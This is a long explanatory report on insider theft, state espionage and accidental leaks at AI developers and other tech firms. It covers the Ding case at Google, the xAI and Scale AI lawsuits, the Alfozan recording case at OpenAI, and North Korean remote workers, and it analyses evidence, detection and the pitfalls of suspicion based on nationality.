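In the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal documents while he looked for a better job in China, and then started a company there. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage, but the judge found that the evidence did not show that a government was involved and later threw out the espionage convictions. Most of the other known cases are civil lawsuits in which an AI company accuses a departing employee or the competitor that hired them, and much of what is public about them is allegation.

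### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps large numbers of chips work efficiently in its data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets he took into seven categories. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for using chips bought from another company, the software that spreads work across thousands of chips, and a custom network card, but they don't include any AI models. A competitor with these documents would know more about how to build a supercomputer for training AI, but would still have to build it and train a model on it.

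He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid the software Google used to watch for files leaving its network. He uploaded the first batch, 129 files, on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. According to The Wire China, whose account draws on the trial, the government regarded 2,425 of those pages (about 17%) as containing trade secrets.

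The defence said the files were personal notes that helped him remember his work. He had taken notes since his first day, including a summary of a self-help book. But this habit doesn't explain why he moved the files out of Google's network in batches while negotiating with another company.

### Two companies in China

Ding was in touch with a recruiter in China from August 2020, who introduced him to six companies over the next year and a half. Meituan turned him down because he lacked experience developing graphics chips. Another company worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's systems were so specialised.

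In the spring of 2022 the recruiter found an employer more interested in Ding. Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, spoke to him in May, the month of the first upload. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding accepted without telling Google.

In August Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal library and suggested that he describe it to Rongshu's software team. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that it applied to the documents but not to what a former employee knew. He was partly right, since engineers can take their general skills to a new employer but not the trade secrets they remember.

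Ding spent five months in China from the end of October 2022. Soon after ChatGPT came out in November, he and Yuan planned to buy thousands of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They pitched the idea to several well-known investment firms, but none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation. Ding had thousands of pages of Google's technical details in a personal account, so this request suggests that he wasn't showing them to investors.

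He left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to sell software for running large clusters of AI chips. At the end of May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in new companies and coaches their founders. Prosecutors said he gave a Google vice president as a reference, created an email account in that man's name and answered MiraclePlus's message himself. They said he also downloaded a voice-disguising program the day before a scheduled call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him and took 7% of the company, a stake for which it normally pays $300,000.

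That November, while still a Google employee, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In his slides, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform on this scale. He also proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to conditions in China.

### How Google found out

Google missed Ding's main uploads for 19 months, but its security staff noticed a later and much smaller batch of 66 files, which he sent from China to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues.

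Six days later, an investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding by video. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, and Fuller noticed that the room was dark and Ding looked dishevelled. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. Meanwhile, a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the door of their California office so that he appeared to be there.

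Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, downloaded the stored documents to his own laptop and resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google received a tip about his presentation in Beijing. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google's software detected the less important copying, but its investigator accepted a false explanation for it. Google discovered the main theft because Ding had promoted his company on a public stage. If he had been more discreet, he might well have boarded his flight before Google found out. The logs that eventually exposed him had recorded the uploads from the start, but Google had no reason to read them closely until someone told it about his other job.

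### Theft and economic espionage in law

US law treats trade secret theft and economic espionage as separate offences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the maximum prison terms as ten years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. The maximum fine is $250,000 for theft and $5 million for espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Espionage also requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, so a theft meant to benefit only a private company doesn't qualify, even if the company is Chinese.

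Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they raised this to seven and added seven counts of espionage, one for each category of secrets. Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument in June 2025, ruling that the statute requires no contact with a government, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. But in the same ruling he found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Two months earlier he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, Law360 reported.

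At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors showed the jury that Ding had cited Chinese government AI policies in presentations to investors. He had discussed funding with Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and listed several state bodies as possible customers. He had also applied to a government talent programme, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power. The defence argued that he had taken notes and started a business, but that the two were unconnected. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them to his personal account.

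A jury took three hours to convict a former Google employee of stealing AI technology for a Chinese firm, finding him guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

On 20 August 2026, Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but acquitted him on all seven espionage counts. At a hearing in June, the judge had explained that the main difficulty was proving what Ding intended at the time of the thefts. The government alleged that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 and later, so he might have formed that aim after the thefts. Prosecutors answered that he could have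 planned it all from the beginning, but Chhabria thought no reasonable jury could be sure of that.

Ding's downloads to his own laptop in December 2023 would have fitted the espionage charge better, because by then he was courting state bodies. But Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never presented the downloads to the jury as a separate theft, and he doubted that the downloads and the uploads were part of the same crime. The acquittal therefore depended partly on how the government built its case, and a prosecution centred on the December downloads might have ended differently.

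The ruling, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Judge Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

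On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, under a 2022 law on trade secret theft. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department as saying that Zhisuan knowingly took part in or benefited from "significant" theft. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions don't strictly contradict the acquittal, because a private company can benefit from a theft that doesn't benefit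 its government. But the department's view of how much the theft mattered is hard to reconcile with the judge's.

The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Telling a founder from an agent

Ding's concealment shows that he knew he was breaking the rules, but it is weak evidence of who was meant to benefit. He copied files in a way that avoided detection, hid his foreign employers, lied to an investigator and had a colleague fake his attendance. A spy would do much the same, but an engineer secretly starting a competing company also has reason to do all of this, since Google would dismiss him if it found out.

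His approaches to the Chinese state are ambiguous too. State-owned companies, public universities and local governments were natural customers for what he was selling, and a founder who wants their money will cite their policies. Suppose that 80% of state agents in Ding's position would court state customers, as would 60% of engineers who steal purely for themselves. Learning that he courted them would raise the odds that he was an agent by only a third (0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33). Those percentages are invented, but courting state customers would be strong evidence only if agents were much more likely to do it than engineers stealing for themselves.

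Better evidence would date from before the copying, such as a request for particular documents, a payment, or a message in which the thief describes what a government will gain. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* likewise lists communications, payments and a documented relationship as the usual proof. None of these is strictly necessary, because under the June 2025 ruling an engineer who had never met an official could still be guilty if he stole files intending to give them to a state laboratory. But without contacts or payments, his intent at the time of the theft is harder to prove, since few people put such intentions in writing.

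The clumsiness of the scheme also counted in Ding's favour. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of espionage. An intelligence service would probably have told him not to appear on stage. This is not conclusive, because real agents can also be careless, as Aldrich Ames was when he paid for his house in cash.

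On the evidence so far, Ding was a malicious insider who acted mainly for himself. A commercial recruiter found him the job at Rongshu, but the reported exchange in which Yuan asked about Google's internal library came after the uploads had begun, so he is closer to a self-initiated insider than a recruited one. Prosecutors themselves ranked money and his company's success above any help to the Chinese state among his motives. His motive matters a great deal for his sentence but less for Google, which lost control of the same documents either way. It also affects who was likely to use them. A state agent would presumably have delivered the files, while Ding seems to have kept them as a reference library for a company that hired two full-time employees.

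### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Accusations between AI developers usually arise when staff change jobs. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in California. In its complaint, xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files about Grok, its chatbot, to storage he controlled, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also said that Li admitted at a meeting on 14 August that he had taken files and hidden the evidence, and that it later found material he had not mentioned.

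If xAI's dates are right, Li sold his shares before he took the files, so he had less to lose if a competitor overtook xAI. But anyone planning to leave a private company has good reason to sell their shares when the company allows it, so the sale alone is not evidence of theft.

In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are while the parties argue the case, and is not a finding that he stole anything.

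That same month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to hire xAI's staff for what they knew. Besides Li, xAI named Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer it accused of sending source code to his own devices before he joined OpenAI. The complaint also described a finance executive who knew how xAI builds data centres so quickly. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other laboratories' trade secrets and called the suit the latest instance of Musk's harassment of the company.

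Lin dismissed this complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a revised one. When deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation by the defendant. Lin found that xAI had described the conduct of its former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told them to take anything or used what they took. She did not decide whether the employees did what xAI said.

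Civil cases raise a problem similar to the one in Ding's case. An engineer's download history doesn't show whether the company that hired the engineer asked for the stolen files, knew about them, or had no idea they existed.

### Other disputes

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former manager, Eugene Ling, in September 2025. It alleged that Ling took more than 100 confidential documents about customers and business strategy, and tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor while still at Scale. Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said that Ling had old files in a personal Google Drive, that Mercor had never opened them, and that it had offered to have them destroyed. Such files would help a competitor sell to the same AI developers, though not build a model.

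OpenAI made an accusation of its own in October 2026, about a former employee who had returned to Apple. Apple denied it.

| Case | Asset | Stage of employment | Apparent motive | Beneficiary | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (Google) | Documents on AI chips and data-centre software | Over a year before he resigned, with downloads just before | Ambition and money | Himself and his start-up | A tip about his presentation, then network logs | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage, both under appeal |
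| Li (xAI) | Confidential files about Grok (alleged) | After he accepted a job elsewhere (alleged) | A new job, according to xAI | Himself or OpenAI (alleged) | xAI's own investigation | Temporary restraining order in September 2025 |
| xAI against OpenAI | Source code and knowledge of data-centre building (alleged) | Around departure (alleged) | New jobs, according to xAI | OpenAI (alleged and denied) | xAI's own investigation | Dismissed in February 2026, with permission to amend |
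| Ling (Scale AI) | Customer and strategy documents (alleged) | Before he left for Mercor (alleged) | A new job, according to Scale AI | Mercor (alleged and denied) | Scale AI's own investigation | Suit filed in September 2025 |

The accusations all concern documents, code or know-how, and the alleged copying happened while the employee was leaving or looking to leave. But Ding's first upload came 19 months before he resigned, so a company that checked only the last few weeks of each departing employee's activity would have found the December downloads and missed nearly everything else.

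None of these cases centres on the theft of a frontier model's weights. Ding's method of pasting material into a notes app could not have worked for weights. At a megabyte each, his 14,000 pages would total 14 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The engineers in these cases also had less use for weights, because a new employer can use a design idea or a piece of code without attracting as much attention as a whole model would.

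### Which cases become public

These few cases can't show how often employees take secrets with them. Like the court cases that CERT's researchers collect, they leave out thefts that nobody noticed and those that employers settled quietly, perhaps to avoid discussing their secrets in court. Google closed its first inquiry into Ding after he signed a promise, and if he had stopped then, the case would not have become public.

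Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. The Justice Department was looking for cases with a link to China, and Ding's had one. Chhabria wondered aloud whether the department would have brought the case without that link. An engineer who took the same documents to a start-up in Texas might have faced only a civil suit or no legal action, so criminal cases probably overstate the share of thefts with a foreign connection.

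Civil suits have a further bias, because companies can use them to compete for staff. California does not let employers enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a trade secret claim is one of the few legal ways to slow down a departing engineer. The order against Li kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI before any court had decided whether he took anything. A suit also warns the colleagues who stay behind, and it takes up the competitor's time and money even if the claim fails. xAI and OpenAI had other reasons to fight, since Musk co-founded OpenAI and was already suing it over other matters. These motives don't make the allegations false, but a company that had suffered a real theft would file much the same complaint as one that mainly wanted to frighten its own engineers. Most of the public evidence about insiders who move between AI developers consists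 of such complaints.

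## State-directed spying: placed agents and recruited employees

A government that wants an AI developer's secrets can send someone to apply for a job there or recruit a current employee. Prosecutors could not show that a government was involved in Linwei Ding's thefts, but governments have used both methods against other companies. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, but it is not yet clear whether a government placed or recruited him.

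### Placing an agent

A placed agent has to get hired, reach a team with something worth stealing, and wait until they can take it without raising suspicion. This can take years. Czechoslovak intelligence sent Karl Koecher to the United States in 1965, where he posed as a refugee from communism. He studied, became a citizen, and started work as a CIA translator in 1973. The FBI arrested him in 1984.

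Some attempts to place an agent fail. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 to seek a job in the US government. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice and then applied to the CIA. The authorities arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any classified information.

AI developers screen applicants less thoroughly than the CIA does, but their technical interviews are hard to pass. Few people can do frontier AI research, and a government that sent one of them abroad would lose that person's work at home. Placing someone in product engineering, IT support or a contractor's team would be easier, though these jobs usually offer less access to research.

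The agent also can't choose which team the company puts them on. Suppose an intelligence service sends 20 applicants, each with a 5% chance of being hired, and one in five of those hired joins a useful team. Each applicant then has a 1% chance of joining a useful team, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

An agent may change sides or lose interest while waiting. Jack Barsky, an East German whom the KGB sent to the United States in 1978, became a programmer at the insurance company MetLife. When the KGB ordered him home in 1988, he refused because he had a young daughter, and falsely told his handlers that he had AIDS.

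### Recruiting an employee

A recruiter has to find a suitable person who already has access, gain their trust and keep them cooperating. Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, did this with an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines. The engineer worked on fan blades and their casings, which GE had an unusual ability to make from composite materials.

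In March 2017 a university in Nanjing invited the engineer to give a talk. He went in June, and Xu, using a false name and claiming to work for a science association, paid him $3,500 and his travel costs. Xu's requests became more specific in 2018. He asked for information about design processes in January and for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop in February. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, which had learned of his trip. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April after he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. An American court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, and the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

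The first request for design information came only ten months after the invitation to lecture in Nanjing. The payment was small, and giving a lecture would not have seemed like spying. The invitation also put Xu in contact with someone who already worked on the technology China wanted. An agent applying for a job would have had no guarantee of working on it.

Xu's branch also used people in America to find candidates. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, bought background reports on eight people, most of them engineers or scientists, and sent the reports to China labelled as exam questions. He later enlisted in the US Army Reserve. A court convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent.

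Saudi officials recruited staff at Twitter even faster. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman in London in December 2014 and received a luxury watch. He looked up private information about a critic of the royal family and later received at least $200,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

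Prosecutors accused Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, of doing far more. According to the criminal complaint, he met the same aide in Washington in May 2015 and began searching user data within about a week. He allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts over the next six months, although his job was to keep the site running and did not require this. Managers confronted him that December. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day and has never stood trial. Both men had joined Twitter before they were approached, so they fit the description of recruited employees.

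### Time, cost and risk

| | Placed agent | Recruited employee |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the first secrets | Often years, as with Koecher | Weeks or months, as at Twitter |
| Cost | Training and support, possibly for several people who never get in | Gifts, fees, travel and an officer's time |
| Main risk of discovery | Background checks, and contact with handlers | An employee who reports the approach, or an investigator who notices it |
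| Choice of target | The employer, but seldom the team | A particular person with known access |
| Reliability | Committed at the start, but may drift away | May hold back, demand more or confess |

A recruiter's biggest risk is that an employee will report the approach. If each employee has a 10% chance of agreeing and a 20% chance of reporting it, and otherwise simply declines, a recruiter who keeps trying until someone agrees or reports it has a one in three chance of success (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2)). A slow approach improves the odds, because an employee has little reason to report an invitation to speak at a university. It also gives the recruiter time to learn much more about the employee before making improper requests. A placed agent avoids this risk because nobody inside the company receives an offer.

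A government that wants a particular secret soon is better served by recruiting an employee than by placing an agent, which means waiting for whatever the agent can reach. A long wait is less attractive at an AI developer, where secrets lose value quickly, but a government might still value an agent who could reach the weights of a much more capable future model.

Some insiders are both recruited employees and placed agents. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, agreed to help Cuban intelligence in 1984, while she had a junior job at the Justice Department. She joined the agency the following year. Because she was already a recruit when she applied, she was also a placed agent by the definition used here.

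### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Korean IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, have used false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. They are by far the largest known group a state has placed in technology companies, and they came mainly to earn wages. United Nations experts estimated that they earn the country $250 million to $600 million a year. The government keeps most of the money and spends some of it on weapons.

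The workers need helpers in the country where they pretend to live. Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, kept company laptops in her home so that workers overseas could log in as if they were in the United States. The Justice Department said her operation used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and earned $17 million. In 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

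In a December 2024 indictment, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans linked to two companies that employed at least 130 IT workers, and said the scheme had brought in $88 million over about six years. That is roughly $113,000 per worker per year, close to the $10,000 a month that managers allegedly told each worker to earn. Some workers also stole source code and threatened to publish it unless their employers paid. Wages seem to have been the main source of income, with extortion adding to it, often when a worker had lost the job or expected to lose it.

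Most of these workers don't count as placed agents, even though a state placed them, because they apparently took the jobs to earn wages. This makes them only somewhat less of a risk to an employer, since they have the same access as someone who came to steal code, and the government can change their instructions. In 2025 prosecutors said that one overseas worker had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

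Hiring checks catch many North Korean applicants but not all. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024. KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in security, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check on a stolen identity. His new laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived. The company noticed, cut the laptop off within about half an hour and said it had lost no data.

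This kind of placement takes few resources because one person can apply for dozens of remote jobs and hold several at once. It would work much less well for the jobs closest to an AI developer's weights, which often require working closely with colleagues in an office for months. A remote contractor who fixes internal tools could still see source code.

### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

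Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that he had been an engineer at Meta and then worked at a start-up. He was an engineer on OpenAI's product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with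 governments. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who had planted it (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). On 5 October, a camera filmed a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him that day.

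Prosecutors also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build the recorder. He allegedly asked about recording triggered by speech, listening live through a browser, and encrypting the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Investigators later reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens contained meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of these included possible trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that some had AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content, and that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government.

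OpenAI found the device after two days. If those dates are right, though, the recordings from early September must have come from another device or an earlier visit, so somebody had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed.

### His contacts with Saudi Arabia

The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from a memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes frequent WhatsApp messages between him and a member of the Saudi royal family during 2025 and 2026, the latest on 5 October. The royal urged him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that the country needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. When the royal asked when he planned to leave OpenAI,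 he reportedly replied that he would not go until his stock had vested (become his to keep).

He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. A note on "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, included finding an apartment and getting a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. After the arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for the flights his wife and son took out of the country. Prosecutors also say he was in contact with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, Focal News reports.

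### The defence and the court

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, but they have said more charges are possible.

His lawyer, David Rizk, argued in a motion for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that the motion assumed their investigation was over. As Bot Mutiny notes, prosecutors say only that the recordings include discussions of what "may be" trade secrets, so their statement does not necessarily conflict with the defence's.

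OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Its statement did not cover conversations in the conference room, which a microphone would capture.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bail, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November, Tse approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay half and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest. The court also required him to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

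The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him a reason to flee. His lawyer said he had complied with every condition. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on the request was set for 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge who acquitted Ding of economic espionage.

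### Which type the allegations fit

If the allegations about the recordings are true, Alfozan was a malicious insider, but nobody has shown how the plan began. Prosecutors have not claimed that anyone sent him to OpenAI. His earlier jobs look like an ordinary engineering career, although a well-prepared placed agent would have one too. His messages with the royal may have started before OpenAI hired him, since prosecutors date them to "throughout 2025". Earlier contact alone would be weak evidence that he was placed, because many people who work abroad stay in touch with influential people at home.

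The royal's reported messages suggest that Alfozan was not a placed agent. A handler would normally want an agent inside OpenAI to stay, but the royal kept asking Alfozan to leave. Trying to hire an engineer is legal, and governments with AI ambitions do it openly. Alfozan would be a recruited employee, as this report uses the term, if someone in Saudi Arabia had asked him to record the meetings or offered him something for the recordings. None of the messages prosecutors have described contains such a request or offer.

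The allegations therefore fit an insider acting on his own initiative at least as well. The recordings, the list of tasks and the planned flight all fall within about six weeks, and Ding likewise collected material while preparing for work in another country. If so, Alfozan could have wanted the recordings to make himself more useful in his next job, without anyone asking for them. But prosecutors have not alleged a motive, and he may have had another reason or may be innocent.

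The Saudi government's help after the arrest is also ambiguous. It shows that officials wanted Alfozan and his family back, but they have given similar help to citizens with no secrets to sell. In 2016 a Saudi consulate provided $100,000 towards the bail of a student in Oregon whom prosecutors accused of killing a girl in a hit-and-run, and he fled the country before his trial. The offer to pay Alfozan's bail is therefore reasonable evidence that he was a flight risk, but it does little to show that he was spying.

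If someone asked the engineer for recordings before September 2026, recruitment would be much more likely. Instructions from before July 2025 to apply to OpenAI would suggest that the engineer was placed there. Without evidence of either, the case is an alleged example of a product engineer recording executives for weeks, and it does not show that a foreign state has penetrated an AI developer.

### Why placed agents may be missing from the record

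Apart from the North Korean workers, placed agents are harder to find in the public record than recruited employees. Deliberate infiltration was also rare in the British study of insider cases. This is partly because recruitment is cheaper and faster. An intelligence service that can pay an engineer $3,500 for a lecture has less reason to spend seven years placing someone.

But placed agents are also harder to catch. They make no sudden change from loyal to disloyal behaviour that a colleague might notice, and an agent who has not yet started spying may have broken no company rule. Montes went undetected for 16 years and Koecher for 11, longer than the leading AI developers have had products that governments want. Volunteers can also go undetected for a long time, though. Robert Hanssen spied on and off for more than 20 years.

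This could distort the record substantially. Suppose that equal numbers of placed agents and recruits began spying on AI developers four years ago, and that the average time to detection is 12 years for placed agents and four for recruits. If the chance of detection stays constant from year to year, investigators would by now have caught about 28% of the placed agents (1 − e^(−4/12)) and 63% of the recruits (1 − e^(−4/4)). The record would contain more than twice as many recruits as placed agents.

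Even an agent whom the authorities identify may never be recorded as a spy. In 2010 the United States deported Alexey Karetnikov, a young Russian who had worked as a software tester at Microsoft for about nine months. Officials linked him to ten Russian agents the FBI had arrested that summer, but they handled his case as an immigration matter and said he had obtained no information. A company may also reject a suspicious applicant without telling anyone, and a counterintelligence service may watch an agent rather than arrest them.

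None of this shows that AI developers employ hidden agents, but the lack of known cases doesn't rule them out, because a few patient agents would probably go undetected. Recruitment is better documented so far, so an AI developer has more reason to expect a state to approach one of its engineers than to place a spy among its applicants. The case for this is weakest for remote jobs with light identity checks, where North Korea has already placed large numbers of people.

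### Why nationality is a poor guide

Intelligence services often approach people with family or cultural ties to their own country. Xu looked for engineers of Chinese origin, and the Saudi officials approached two Twitter employees who spoke Arabic. Such ties make an employee more likely to be approached, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the employee will accept. Abouammo and Shriver were American citizens, as was Chapman, who helped the North Koreans.

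Even if employees from one country were much more likely to be spies than their colleagues, nearly all of them would be innocent. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff, 500 of them from a country that spies aggressively. Suppose also that one in 500 of this group works for a foreign government, compared with one in 5,000 of the others. At these rates, which are invented and deliberately high, the company should expect one agent among the 500 and 0.9 among the other 4,500. If it suspected everyone from that country, it would be wrong about 499 of the 500 and still miss nearly half of the agents.

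American prosecutors have made this kind of mistake. In 2015 they charged Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, with sharing the design of a device called a pocket heater with colleagues in China. Other physicists explained that his emails concerned a different technology, and prosecutors dropped the case. They also dropped charges against Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist whom they had accused of improperly using a database of American dams. The government later agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

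In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Kim studied economic espionage and trade secret cases from 1997 to 2015. About a fifth of defendants with Asian names were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the share among defendants with Western names. Names are an imperfect guide to ancestry, and a person who escapes conviction is not necessarily innocent. But a gap this large is hard to explain if investigators applied the same standard of evidence to everyone.

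In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that came to include cases against many academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. Several of those cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme in 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

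Mistaken suspicion can also make a real recruiter's work easier. An employee who receives a strange invitation, or a threat against relatives abroad, is less likely to tell an employer that already suspects people from their country. The GE engineer's cooperation led to Xu's arrest, and a company that wants similar help needs its staff to believe they can report an approach without becoming suspects themselves.

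## Leaks without theft: careless and deceived staff at AI developers

Some of the AI industry's secrets have leaked without spying or theft. Employees have accidentally published code or left files open to the internet, and outsiders have passed on models that a developer trusted them to keep private. Staff mistakes have exposed code, plans, customer data and access to unreleased models. No public report describes a mistake that released the weights of a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private.

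### Anthropic's website and Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible without a login. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, the files were in the system Anthropic used to manage its website, which made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Many were leftover images and logos, but some described a private retreat for European chief executives and Mythos, an unreleased model that Anthropic called its most capable yet. Anthropic closed access after Fortune told it about the problem on 26 March, but it is unclear how long the files had been open. The company blamed human error, though an employee who uploaded a draft may not have known that the system would make it public.

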